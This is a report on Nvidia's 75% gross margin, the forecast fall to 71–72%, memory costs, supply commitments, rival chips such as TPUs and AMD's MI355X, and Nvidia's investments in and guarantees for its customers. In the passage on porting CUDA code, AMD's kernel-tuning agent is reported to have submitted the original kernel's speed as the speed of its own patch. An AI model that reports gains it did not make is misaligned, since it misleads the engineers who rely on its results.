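# Nvidia's profit margins, competing AI chips and circular financing

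## What Nvidia sells, who buys it and how the money moves

Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs chips and computer systems on which developers train and run much of the world's AI. Contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make its chips, and other firms supply the memory and assemble the machines. Until a few years ago, Nvidia's main business was graphics cards for computer games. In the three months to late October 2026, AI data centers brought in about 93% of its sales. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, a share more typical of software companies than hardware makers.

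Two developments are relevant to that figure. Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own AI chips, and other chip companies, such as AMD, are selling competing ones. Nvidia has also begun buying shares in some of its customers and promising to pay the rent of others if they default.

### Chips, racks and software

To the computer that runs it, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To answer a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, and turns the result back into words, one fragment of text at a time. Training uses the same arithmetic on far more text, and also adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the next predictions. Each multiplication is simple, but there are an enormous number of them. Most do not depend on one another, so a machine can do many at the same time.

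An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles varied tasks with a modest number of powerful cores. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, with very fast memory next to them to keep them supplied with data. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because the company first built them to draw images, which takes the same kind of parallel arithmetic.

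A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, and a big training run spreads the work over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. A chip waiting for data still costs its owner money, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips, and Nvidia therefore sells both. Its newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet, or rack, that holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with connections fast enough for software to treat the 72 GPUs almost as one. Nvidia began shipping it in the quarter to October 2026, and its results release, as printed in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, lists racks already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Nvidia also sells the network that connects the racks and supplies the software, most importantly CUDA, a programming platform that developers have used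 to write AI code for well over a decade.

Converge Digest dated Nvidia's change from selling parts to selling whole systems to 2025, when the company increased production of Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. That November, according to CIO Dive, chief financial officer Colette Kress described Nvidia as an AI data center infrastructure company that had started out in gaming GPUs. Blackwood (2026) argued in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that networking, memory capacity, power, cooling and software increasingly determine how much useful work an installation does, so a cloud operator can no longer choose on GPU speed alone. Blackwood also noted that Nvidia gave neither the number of Vera Rubin racks it had shipped nor their average price. Outsiders therefore have to guess how much of its revenue growth comes from selling more racks and how much from higher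 prices.

### The buyers

Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest clouds and data centers, are the biggest group of buyers. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They use accelerators for their own products, such as search, advertising and assistants, and all but Meta have also long rented out computing on a large scale. They pay for much of this from the profits of older businesses. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Without older businesses of that size, they depend far more on borrowed money and a small number of large customers.

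AI labs, the companies that train frontier models, are the best-known users, and they mostly rent from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Anthropic, for example, gets its Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, according to an Nvidia release on TechPowerUp. The rest are ordinary firms and governments, which often want computing inside their own borders.

The latest figures cover the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the third of Nvidia's fiscal year 2027, which ends in January 2027. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatic summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, splits that sum into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from a group that Nvidia labels "AI Clouds, Industrial,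 & Enterprise", which covers all other data center customers. The July columns in the table come from the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August.

| Revenue, $ billion | Quarter to July 27, 2025 | Quarter to July 26, 2026 | Quarter to October 25, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscalers | 24.2 | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.5 |
| All data centers | 41.1 | 89.0 | 107.6 |
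| Edge computing (PCs, cars and other devices) | 5.6 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Total | 46.7 | 96.2 | 115.8 |

Hyperscalers thus provide about 56% of data center sales and the other group 44%. The other group's sales rose 195% over the year to October, according to secwatch.observer, which implies growth of roughly 70% for the hyperscalers. This matters for the financing question because the faster-growing group includes the neoclouds, the buyers most in need of outside money.

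Nvidia decides which customers belong in each group and can reclassify them. During the quarter to July 2026, it moved one company, which it did not name, from the second group to the hyperscalers because the company's business model had changed. Nvidia had originally reported almost equal revenue from the two groups for the three months to April 2026, with $37.9 billion from hyperscalers and $37.4 billion from the rest. The restated figures are about $43.1 billion and $32.2 billion, so that one company accounted for about $5.2 billion of purchases in the quarter.

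The groups also don't show who uses the chips. When an AI lab rents GPUs, Nvidia's sale of those GPUs counts as hyperscaler revenue if the lab rents from Google, but in the other group if it rents from CoreWeave. Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy through them. The direct customers include the manufacturers that build servers for the clouds. Nvidia attributes revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, so $27.0 billion of the $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026 appears under Taiwan, where many of those manufacturers are based. One direct customer made up 16% of that quarter's revenue, but the filing does not show whether it was a cloud or a server builder acting for several clouds.

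Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, with no sales of data center computing chips to China included. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so the forecast is 12% above the quarter to October in total but only about 4% above it per week. Kress, who gave the forecast, has also been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned in November 2026. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that she told analysts to expect growth of 75% in the following fiscal year.

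### Gross margin

Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sold, divided by revenue. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 26, 2026 give a clean case. Revenue was $96,221 million and cost of revenue was $24,079 million, which leaves a gross profit of $72,142 million:

72,142 ÷ 96,221 = 0.750, or 75.0%.

Nvidia charged its customers about four dollars for every dollar its goods cost. Cost of revenue includes what Nvidia pays others for chips, memory and assembly. In that quarter it also included $784 million of provisions against inventory, which is money set aside for stock that Nvidia may not be able to sell at full value. Those provisions reduced the margin by about 0.8 percentage points.

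Gross margin leaves out research and development because it is not a direct cost. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on it in the same three months and another $1.4 billion on sales and administration. That left operating income of $63.7 billion, or 66% of revenue. Gross margin is still better for studying competition because it tracks the gap between what a buyer pays for a rack and what the rack costs Nvidia to supply. It was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier.

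The formula also excludes anything a seller gives its customer outside the sale. If Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it records them as an asset on its balance sheet, and the purchase changes neither revenue nor cost of revenue.

### The path of a dollar

An AI lab spends part of each dollar from chatbot subscriptions on renting computers, and part on salaries and other costs. Suppose the rent takes 60 cents. The cloud company that receives it has to pay for electricity, buildings, staff and interest. If half of the rent goes to recover what the company paid Nvidia for racks, 30 cents of the subscriber's dollar pay for Nvidia's products. At a margin of 75%, Nvidia passes 7.5 cents to its suppliers and keeps 22.5 cents as gross profit. The 60 and 30 cents are illustrative, and the real shares differ from lab to lab.

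The payments happen in the reverse order. The cloud buys the rack first, and Nvidia generally expects payment shortly after delivery, though it has given financially strong buyers with large projects between 90 days and a year to pay. The cloud then rents the rack out for several years. Most of the subscription revenue meant to pay for a rack delivered in October 2026 will therefore come later, and someone has to cover the gap. Hyperscalers can use their profits, neoclouds borrow, and labs whose subscription revenue does not yet cover their costs raise money from investors, who expect that it eventually will.

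Huang thought the money already comes from use. In the results Nvidia (2026) published in August, he called AI's tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, "productive and profitable". If he was right, the gap is an ordinary delay between building something and earning from it, as with a railway or a power station. Nvidia's revenue doesn't show whether he was right, because a rack adds the same amount to it whether the buyer used subscribers' money or investors' money.

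Nvidia can also supply the money that customers spend on its products. In the simplest case, it pays $1 billion for new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on Nvidia racks. Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue and $250 million of cost, for a gross margin of 75%, as on any other sale. After getting its $1 billion back and paying its suppliers $250 million, it has $250 million less cash than it started with, and it owns the shares. In substance, it has swapped the racks for a stake in its customer. Revenue and gross margin for the quarter of the sale are the same whether the stake is really worth $1 billion, in which case Nvidia got full price for the racks, or turns out to be worthless, in which case it gave them away.

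A lab that receives Nvidia's money also spends it on staff and electricity, and may rent Nvidia's chips from a cloud company that would have bought them anyway. In the six months to July 26, 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue for the half-year. It spent $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. The $42.4 billion is the most that could have come back as sales from the share purchases Nvidia made in those six months. The true amount must be lower, because the figure covers all its share purchases, whoever received the money.

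Money can circulate in a similar way without Nvidia buying shares. Under agreements worth up to $36 billion, neoclouds buy Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from them. The commitment shrinks as other tenants take the capacity. In August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to guarantee leases, up to $105 billion, for an affiliate of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at a data center site in Ohio. Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults, and in exchange the site will house Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively.

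In vendor financing, a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. Circular financing is vendor financing in which the customer spends the money, or money raised on the seller's credit, on the seller's products.

Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, at least three percentage points below its July level. What can push the margin down, and how far? How well do Nvidia's reported sales of $115.8 billion in three months reflect demand from the people and firms who pay to use AI?

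## Price and cost behind the 75% margin

Nvidia's gross margin has been close to 75% for only four quarters. It fell to 60.5% in the three months to April 2025, and the company expects another, smaller fall in the quarter to January 2027. A gross margin falls when prices fall or costs rise. The difference matters for a company with new competitors, because higher costs for shared inputs usually affect those competitors too.

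### The margin since early 2025

| Quarter ended | Revenue, $ billion | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 27, 2025 | 44.1 | 60.5% |
| July 27, 2025 | 46.7 | 72.4% |
| October 26, 2025 | 57.0 | 73.4% |
| January 25, 2026 | 68.1 | 75.0% |
| April 26, 2026 | 81.6 | 74.9% |
| July 26, 2026 | 96.2 | 75.0% |
| October 25, 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 130.0 | 71% to 72% |

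The first row is the difference between the six-month and three-month figures in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Its low margin came mostly from the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for China with reduced performance to satisfy US export rules. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license for the H20. This left Nvidia with chips it could not sell and commitments to buy parts it could not use, for which it took a $4.5 billion charge, according to a summary of one of its filings by Game Industry Library (2025).

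The charge reduced the margin by about 10 percentage points on revenue of $44.1 billion. Nvidia reversed $180 million of it in the following quarter, which accounted for about 0.4 points of that quarter's 72.4% margin.

The H20 charge explains only part of the dip. Without it, the margin for the quarter to April 2025 would have been a little under 71%, still nearly four points below the 74.6% that Nvidia (2025) reported for the quarter to October 2024. Over those months, Nvidia was moving from its Hopper generation to the first Blackwell racks, which had many more parts and were harder to build. The margin recovered as Blackwell production grew, and Nvidia (2026) reported 75.0% for the quarter to January 2026. Nvidia credited the year-on-year rise in its July 2026 margin to a better mix of products from Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the same generation. For January 2027, when it will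 again be in the early months of a new generation, Nvidia forecasts a margin close to the early 2025 figure without the H20 charge.

### Nvidia's explanation of the coming fall

On August 26, 2026, Kress warned investors in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the margin would fall. She blamed memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". She forecast a margin of 74% for the quarter to October, 71% to 72% for the quarter to January, and 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Price increases would take effect in the first quarter of that fiscal year. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the lower margin forecast the only blemish in that day's report and also attributed it to memory.

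The margin for the October quarter was 74.8%, above the range of 73.5% to 74.5% that she had forecast. Nvidia nevertheless kept its forecast for January.

Kress did not name the start of Vera Rubin production as a cause, though the timing fits. Manufacturers usually waste more material on a new product at first, and a new generation pulled the margin down in 2025. The only quarter of data so far is mild evidence against this explanation. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That was nearly a fifth of data center sales, but the company's margin fell by only 0.2 points. Margins on early Vera Rubin racks may be almost as high as on Blackwell, or better margins on Blackwell may have made up the difference. The effect could also grow as Vera Rubin's share of sales rises.

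Kress also said that AI construction is causing much of the memory shortage, so the higher cost comes from the same demand that drives Nvidia's growth. She is probably right, but this is less reassuring than she made it sound, because memory is likely to get cheap again when AI construction slows, which is also when Nvidia would be selling less.

The margin falls before it recovers because Nvidia already pays more for memory but set the prices of many customer orders before the increase. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026), a Korean news report published after the November results, says that Nvidia finds it hard to raise prices on those orders and will build the higher costs into new ones. Nvidia bears the increase on the old orders until they run out.

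A lower margin does not have to mean a lower profit. At the midpoint of its forecast, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $93 billion in the January quarter, up from $87 billion in the October quarter. But the January quarter is a week longer. Per week, gross profit would be flat at about $6.6 billion, while the cost of revenue would rise 18%.

### The arithmetic of a $100 system

A system that costs Nvidia $25 and sells for $100 has a 75% margin. For the margin to fall to 71.5%, the middle of the January forecast, the cost has to rise to 28.5% of the price.

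Either a higher cost or a lower price can reduce the margin from 75% to 71.5%. At a price of $100 and a cost of $25, the margin falls to 71.5% if the cost rises 14% to $28.50 or if the price falls about 12% to $87.70. In both cases, the cost becomes 28.5% of the price.

| Case | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $100.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 | 75.0% |
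| Cost up 14%, same price | $100.00 | $28.50 | $71.50 | 71.5% |
| Price down 12.3%, same cost | $87.70 | $25.00 | $62.70 | 71.5% |
| Cost up 14%, price up by the same $3.50 | $103.50 | $28.50 | $75.00 | 72.5% |
| Cost up 14%, price up 14% | $114.00 | $28.50 | $85.50 | 75.0% |

The second and third rows have the same margin, so an investor who sees only the margin cannot tell a price cut from a rise in costs. But the price cut reduces Nvidia's profit by $12.30 per system, and the rise in costs reduces it by only $3.50. At a margin this high, a small percentage change in price affects profit more than a much larger percentage change in cost.

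In the fourth row, Nvidia raises its price by the same dollar amount as its costs. It earns the same profit per system as before, but its margin falls to 72.5%, the middle of Kress's forecast for fiscal 2028. A margin of 72% to 73% that year would therefore be compatible with no loss of profit per system. To get back to 75%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by four dollars for every extra dollar of cost, which would make its profit per system higher than before memory prices rose.

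A change in the mix of products can also move the margin, even if prices and costs stay the same. If half of Nvidia's sales carry a margin of 75% and the other half 68%, its overall margin is 71.5%. The Hopper chips that Nvidia shipped to China under license in the quarter to July 2026 lowered its margin in this way, according to Kress, though they were under 1% of data center revenue. Write-offs could also lower the margin. A charge of $4.5 billion, the size of the one for the H20, would take about 3.5 points off the margin on revenue of $130 billion, as much as the whole fall from July's 75% to the middle of the January forecast. Nvidia has not forecast such a charge.

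### What goes into the $25

An accelerator is built around a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC makes many dies on each silicon wafer, so the cost of a usable die depends on the price of the wafer and how many of its dies work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic die. It consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked in layers so that data can travel to the processor along many short paths at once. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM.

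Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a common base with very fine wiring. A fault at this stage ruins the good dies and memory in the package. If one package in 20 fails, the parts cost about 5% more per working accelerator. Other firms then test the accelerators and assemble them into racks with CPUs, network switches, cables and cooling equipment.

Nvidia doesn't publish what it pays for any of these, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the GPUs account for $70 of the $100 system and cost $14 to make, half of it for memory, and that the rest of the rack sells for $30 and costs $11. The margin is then 80% on the GPUs and 63% on the rest. Together they cost $25, which gives the 75% margin that the company reports.

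This is why outsiders who estimate the margin on one GPU from the cost of its parts usually get a higher figure than Nvidia's own. The company's margin also reflects gaming products, provisions against unsold stock, and the other equipment in the rack, much of which Nvidia buys from suppliers who earn a margin themselves, so it can be 75% even if the margin on a chip is 80%.

In the example, memory makes up $7 of the $25. A 50% rise in its price would add $3.50 and lower the company's margin to 71.5% if nothing else changed. If memory made up $10, a 35% rise would be enough. Memory prices have moved by more than that in past booms and slumps, so Kress's explanation could account for a fall of that size.

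### Telling a rise in costs from a price cut

The most direct evidence would be what buyers pay for the same system from one quarter to the next, and reports point to increases. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that companies building servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others had told some of Nvidia's largest customers about price increases, in many cases of more than 15%. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell chips, and vary with the chip generation and the amount of memory. The timing fits Kress's statement that price increases would take effect in the quarter starting in February 2027.

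Suppose Nvidia raises its price for the $100 system by 15%, to $115, and its margin falls from 75% to 72.5%. Its cost must then have risen 26%, from $25 to about $31.60. Its gross profit per system would still rise, from $75 to about $83.40. The 15% is the increase for complete servers, though, which contain parts that Nvidia doesn't sell, so Nvidia's own increase could be smaller or larger.

Comparing prices between generations is much less useful, because the product changes. Kress said that Nvidia's potential revenue from a one-gigawatt data center has grown from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Part of that growth comes from higher prices for faster GPUs, and part from selling CPUs, switches and other equipment that customers used to buy elsewhere or did without. Outsiders cannot separate the two without rack numbers and prices.

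The memory makers' accounts also support Kress. In a June 2026 note on Micron, S&P Global (2026) described customer agreements with at least $100 billion of legally enforceable revenue. Customers backed these agreements with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. The deposits are tied to take-or-pay terms, under which a customer pays for the agreed amount whether or not it takes delivery. Buyers accept such terms when they are worried about getting any memory at all. Micron's management expected memory to stay scarce beyond 2027.

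Expensive memory should also lower the margins of other companies that sell accelerators. If AMD's margin on its AI chips falls at about the same time as Nvidia's, shared costs are the likely reason, while a fall in Nvidia's margin alone would make a price cut a more likely explanation. The comparison is rough because companies sign memory contracts at different times and on different terms.

Nvidia also says it cannot make enough to meet demand. In August 2026, its customers' forecasts implied that its sales could double in the following fiscal year, but Kress forecast growth of about 70% because supply was limited, a figure she raised to 75% in November, as Wheatley reported. A company with more orders than it can fill has little reason to cut prices. This evidence is weaker than the price notices because customers may ask for more than they need in a shortage, and some of them depend on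 Nvidia's financing.

The evidence favors rising costs as the main cause of the margin decline forecast for January. If Kress is right, the margin should begin to recover between February and April 2027, when the higher prices take effect. If it stays at 71% through 2027 while memory prices level off, memory costs would be hard to accept as the explanation.

Nvidia expects its margin in fiscal 2028 to stay two to three points below its recent level for a full year after raising its prices. Memory costs that keep rising could explain this, as could a decision to pass on costs without adding a markup. Nvidia may also be limiting its price increases because some of its largest buyers could switch to other chips. Each explanation would produce the same margin, so the forecast is not enough to tell them apart. The evidence above also doesn't cover what Nvidia gives buyers outside the invoice,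 such as investments or guarantees.

### Supply commitments

Nvidia has responded to the shortage by ordering much further ahead. Its supply-related commitments, which are promises to buy wafers, memory or other inputs in the future, were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Nvidia's commentary on that quarter, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. They were $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, an increase Nvidia attributed mainly to memory. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to 박, again mostly because of multi-year memory contracts.

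Some of that growth reflects Nvidia's larger size, so the last column of the table divides the commitments by the company's cost of revenue in the same quarter.

| Date | Supply commitments, $ billion | Cost of revenue in the quarter, $ billion | Commitments in quarters of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 26, 2025 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| April 26, 2026 | 119 | 20.5 | 5.8 |
| July 26, 2026 | 279 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
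| October 25, 2026 | 390 | 29.2 | 13.4 |

In one year, Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from about ten months' worth of inputs to $390 billion, more than three years' worth at the current rate. They will cover less time than that because costs are growing fast. At the sales growth and margin that Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, its costs that year would be about $204 billion, and the commitments would cover just under two years.

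The commitments secure scarce parts for Nvidia. Kress told analysts in August that they were essential for increasing Vera Rubin production and gave the company confidence in its forecast. They may also hurt competitors, who cannot get the memory that Nvidia has reserved. Fortune noted that the ability of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta to rely more on their own chips will depend partly on how much memory they can get.

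Nvidia must pay for the supplies it has committed to buy even if it sells less than it expects. These commitments do not appear as a cost in its accounts until the goods arrive or Nvidia decides it will not be able to use them and takes a charge. The present margin of about 75% therefore reflects almost none of the risk that customers will want fewer racks in 2028. The H20 charge is a small example of this risk, covering both chips Nvidia already held and parts it had promised to buy.

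If Nvidia wrote off 10% of the $390 billion, the charge would be $39 billion. Taken in a single quarter with revenue of $130 billion and a margin of 71.5% before the charge, it would cut the reported margin to 41.5%. Spread over forecast revenue for all of fiscal 2028, about $741 billion, it would lower the margin by about five points.

Sales could have come in about a third below Nvidia's forecasts before it had promised to buy more than it needed. Of the $279 billion committed in July 2026, $179 billion fell due by January 2028, and the forecasts imply a cost of revenue of about $270 billion over those 18 months. Nvidia also had $32 billion of inventory, so a somewhat smaller shortfall would have been enough. The $111 billion added by October lowers that threshold further, by an amount that depends on when those contracts fall due. If all of it fell due by January 2028, the commitments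 would slightly exceed the expected cost, but multi-year contracts probably extend well beyond that date. The $88 billion due in the following year, fiscal 2029, is harder to judge because Nvidia has published no sales forecast for it.

Nvidia could redirect some of these inputs more easily than the H20, which it had built for one country. It could use wafer capacity and memory for whichever products were selling, ask suppliers to delay deliveries or try to resell what it did not need. These options would help least in a general slump in AI spending, when other chip companies would also have too much memory. Falling memory prices could hurt Nvidia even if its sales held up. If its contracts lock in the shortage prices of 2026, a competitor that waited could buy the same memory for less and undercut it.

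## What a buyer's alternative does to Nvidia's price

If Nvidia is holding back price increases because some buyers could switch, how much it can charge depends on what those buyers would pay to do the same work on another chip, which can be far more than that chip's price.

### The price ceiling

Total cost of ownership is what a chip costs its buyer over its life, including power, networking, buildings and finance as well as the price. Dividing it by the work the chip does in that time gives a cost per unit of work, such as dollars per million tokens. A buyer who cares only about cost will choose Nvidia as long as

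(Nvidia's price + Nvidia's running cost) ÷ Nvidia's work

is no higher than

(rival's price + rival's running cost + switching cost) ÷ rival's work.

Switching cost covers moving software, staff and buildings to a different chip. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for Nvidia's price gives the most that Nvidia can charge:

highest price = (Nvidia's work ÷ rival's work) × (rival's price + rival's running cost + switching cost) − Nvidia's running cost

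Suppose, again with invented figures, that Nvidia's system does 1.5 times the work of a rival's. The rival's system sells for $50, costs $20 to run and costs $10 to switch to. Nvidia's system costs $25 to run. The ceiling on Nvidia's price is then 1.5 × (50 + 20 + 10) − 25 = $95, nearly twice the rival's price for 1.5 times the work.

If the switching cost falls from $10 to $2 per rival system, the ceiling on Nvidia's price falls from $95 to $83. The ceiling falls by $12 because the buyer needs 1.5 rival systems to replace one of Nvidia's and saves $8 on each. If Nvidia charges the full ceiling and its system costs $24 to make, its gross profit falls from $71 to $59. The table shows how other changes would affect gross profit.

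| Change from the starting case | Ceiling | Gross margin at a cost of $24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $95 | 74.7% |
| Switching cost falls from $10 to $2 | $83 | 71.1% |
| Rival cuts its price from $50 to $40 | $80 | 70.0% |
| Nvidia's lead in work shrinks from 1.5 to 1.3 | $79 | 69.6% |
| Nvidia's running cost rises from $25 to $30 | $90 | 73.3% |

### Work, running cost and resale value

Work is the hardest term to measure. Chip makers advertise peak speeds that their chips rarely approach, because the chips often wait for data or slow down to stay within power limits. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, used 30% of peak as a rule of thumb for Nvidia's chips in training. They estimated that Anthropic rents Google's accelerators, the tensor processing units (TPUs), for $1.60 an hour each. At that price, Anthropic would need to use only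 19% of a TPU's peak to match Nvidia's GB300 on cost per unit of work. If it reached 40%, as they thought its engineers could, the same work would cost 52% less than on Nvidia's chips. The 30% and 40% figures are assumptions, and a buyer with weaker engineers would face a different ceiling on Nvidia's price.

Running cost includes electricity, cooling, space, staff and interest. A seller that provides cheap capital lowers the running cost of its own chips, so it can keep a higher invoice price. Power efficiency affects a buyer's income as well as its electricity bill, because a site with a fixed power supply earns less from chips that do less work per megawatt.

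A price comparison between Nvidia's chips and an alternative should include the cost of networking for both, since a cheap chip may need an expensive network to do the same job. Nvidia's racks link 72 GPUs closely, while Google's network can link up to 9,216 TPUs. But TPUs need racks three times the standard width, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview with SemiAnalysis's founder. A company that has already designed its building for Nvidia's racks would also have to pay to alter the building if it switched to TPUs.

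Buyers can also subtract each chip's expected resale value from its cost. If Nvidia's system in the example will resell for $15 and the rival's for $5, the ceiling rises from $95 to $102.50. Nvidia's chips should be easier to resell because more buyers already have software for them.

A cloud company that rents out chips can best measure a chip's work by the rent it earns. In July 2026, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) put the average on-demand rent at $7.80 an hour for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, and $4.71 for AMD's MI355X. If the chips in the example earned rents in that ratio, about 1.66 to 1, the ceiling for a cloud company would be about $107. A neocloud may therefore accept a price that an AI lab would refuse, as long as its tenants keep paying extra for Nvidia's chips.

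### CUDA and the cost of switching

The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* describes how CUDA includes ready-made code and debugging tools that took Nvidia years to build. Much of an AI system's speed comes from kernels, small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Programmers tune them to a particular chip's memory and layout. A lab that moves to AMD has to rewrite its kernels for ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, check that they give the right answers and tune them again.

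Translating the code doesn't remove the whole cost of switching chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argued that the "CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA, because developers also design their models for the chips they own. The Chinese lab DeepSeek designed part of one model around Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs don't run it well.

Most of the cost of switching is fixed, so large buyers pay much less of it per rack. If moving a model takes $50 million of engineering, a lab with 1,000 racks pays $50,000 per rack, while a company with ten racks pays $5 million per rack. The most Nvidia can charge before a customer would do better to switch is therefore lowest for its largest customers.

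AI coding agents have made porting cheaper in 2026, at least for skilled teams. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, used Claude over a weekend to port the company's internal software for running its models to AMD chips. SemiAnalysis's own team of "2.5 engineers" used agents to get newly released models running on AMD and Nvidia hardware, and thought this would have been impossible three to six months earlier. AMD's agent for writing and tuning kernels sped up one workload on the MI355X by about 22%. AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* also announced a multiyear project with Anthropic to use Claude on ROCm. AMD and Anthropic both have products to promote, so SemiAnalysis's experience is better evidence than theirs.

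Checking the new code has not become as easy as writing it. AMD had to stop its agent from submitting the original kernel's speed as the speed of its own patch. Until June 2026, a fault in one AMD kernel could make a model write fluent but wrong text, and the model scored zero on a mathematics test. Agents also need chips to test their code on, and Shan and colleagues reported that AMD's engineers did not have enough. AMD's optimizations sometimes still failed when engineers combined them across many machines, which is how large labs run their models. Earlier in the year, a user had reported porting CUDA code to ROCm in 30 minutes. Zuhair, in *The "Famous" Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA's CUDA Backend*, thought this might work for simple kernels but not for complex ones.

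Agents can also tune software for Nvidia's chips. If they cut the switching cost in the example from $10 to $2 but raise Nvidia's lead in work from 1.5 to 1.65, the ceiling falls only from $95 to about $94. Cheaper porting therefore threatens Nvidia's price mainly if rivals' software improves faster than Nvidia's.

### Discounts won by a threat

A buyer may benefit from a cheaper alternative without switching to it. Suppose Nvidia charges $95 for a system, and a lab cuts its switching cost to $2 by porting its software as an experiment. Nvidia can now keep the lab only by charging $83 or less. It would make $59 on each system at $83 and nothing if the lab left, so it should offer the discount. The lab then gets the lower price without buying any rival chips. This works only if Nvidia believes that the lab could obtain enough rival chips and run its models on them. Nvidia also has no reason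 to offer the discount if another customer would pay $95 for the same system.

The best-known example is from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described this as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated by threatening to switch. But Patel and colleagues thought Nvidia was offering the leading labs equity investment instead of price cuts, which would reduce its gross margin and alarm its investors. TBPN Digest also linked the 30% to an equity arrangement. The 30% therefore refers to the value of the investment to OpenAI, not a lower invoice price.

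The claim that OpenAI had not yet used TPUs is also doubtful. In June 2025, The Information's *Google Convinces OpenAI to Use TPU Chips in Win Against Nvidia* reported, citing a person involved, that OpenAI had recently begun renting them to run ChatGPT and other products. That would have made a threat to switch more credible, but OpenAI would already have switched some of its work.

A saving of 30% would fit SemiAnalysis's cost estimates. Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs an outside customer up to 30% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200, with about 10% less peak performance. At the full 30%, and with no switching cost, the GB200's total cost would have to fall by about 22% to match the TPU's cost per unit of peak performance. If the purchase price makes up 79% of the total, as in the $95 example, Nvidia would have to cut that price by 28%. The saving and the cost estimates come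 from the same firm, so the estimates are not independent support for the saving.

It's harder to show that the threat caused the investment. Nvidia has also invested in neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which are much less able to switch. According to Patel and colleagues, these companies have reason to avoid rival chips because they want to secure Nvidia's newest systems. Nvidia may have invested in OpenAI partly to secure future orders, as it might with any large customer. OpenAI's case supports the idea that Nvidia gives its strongest customers something of value that doesn't appear on the invoice, but it is weak evidence that a threat alone was worth 30%.

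### Rents during the shortage

The ceiling assumes the buyer can get the rival's system at its normal price, but in 2026 buyers often could not get any system quickly. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that half the cloud providers the firm asked had sold out of Hopper chips, and that customers had already booked all new capacity due before August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

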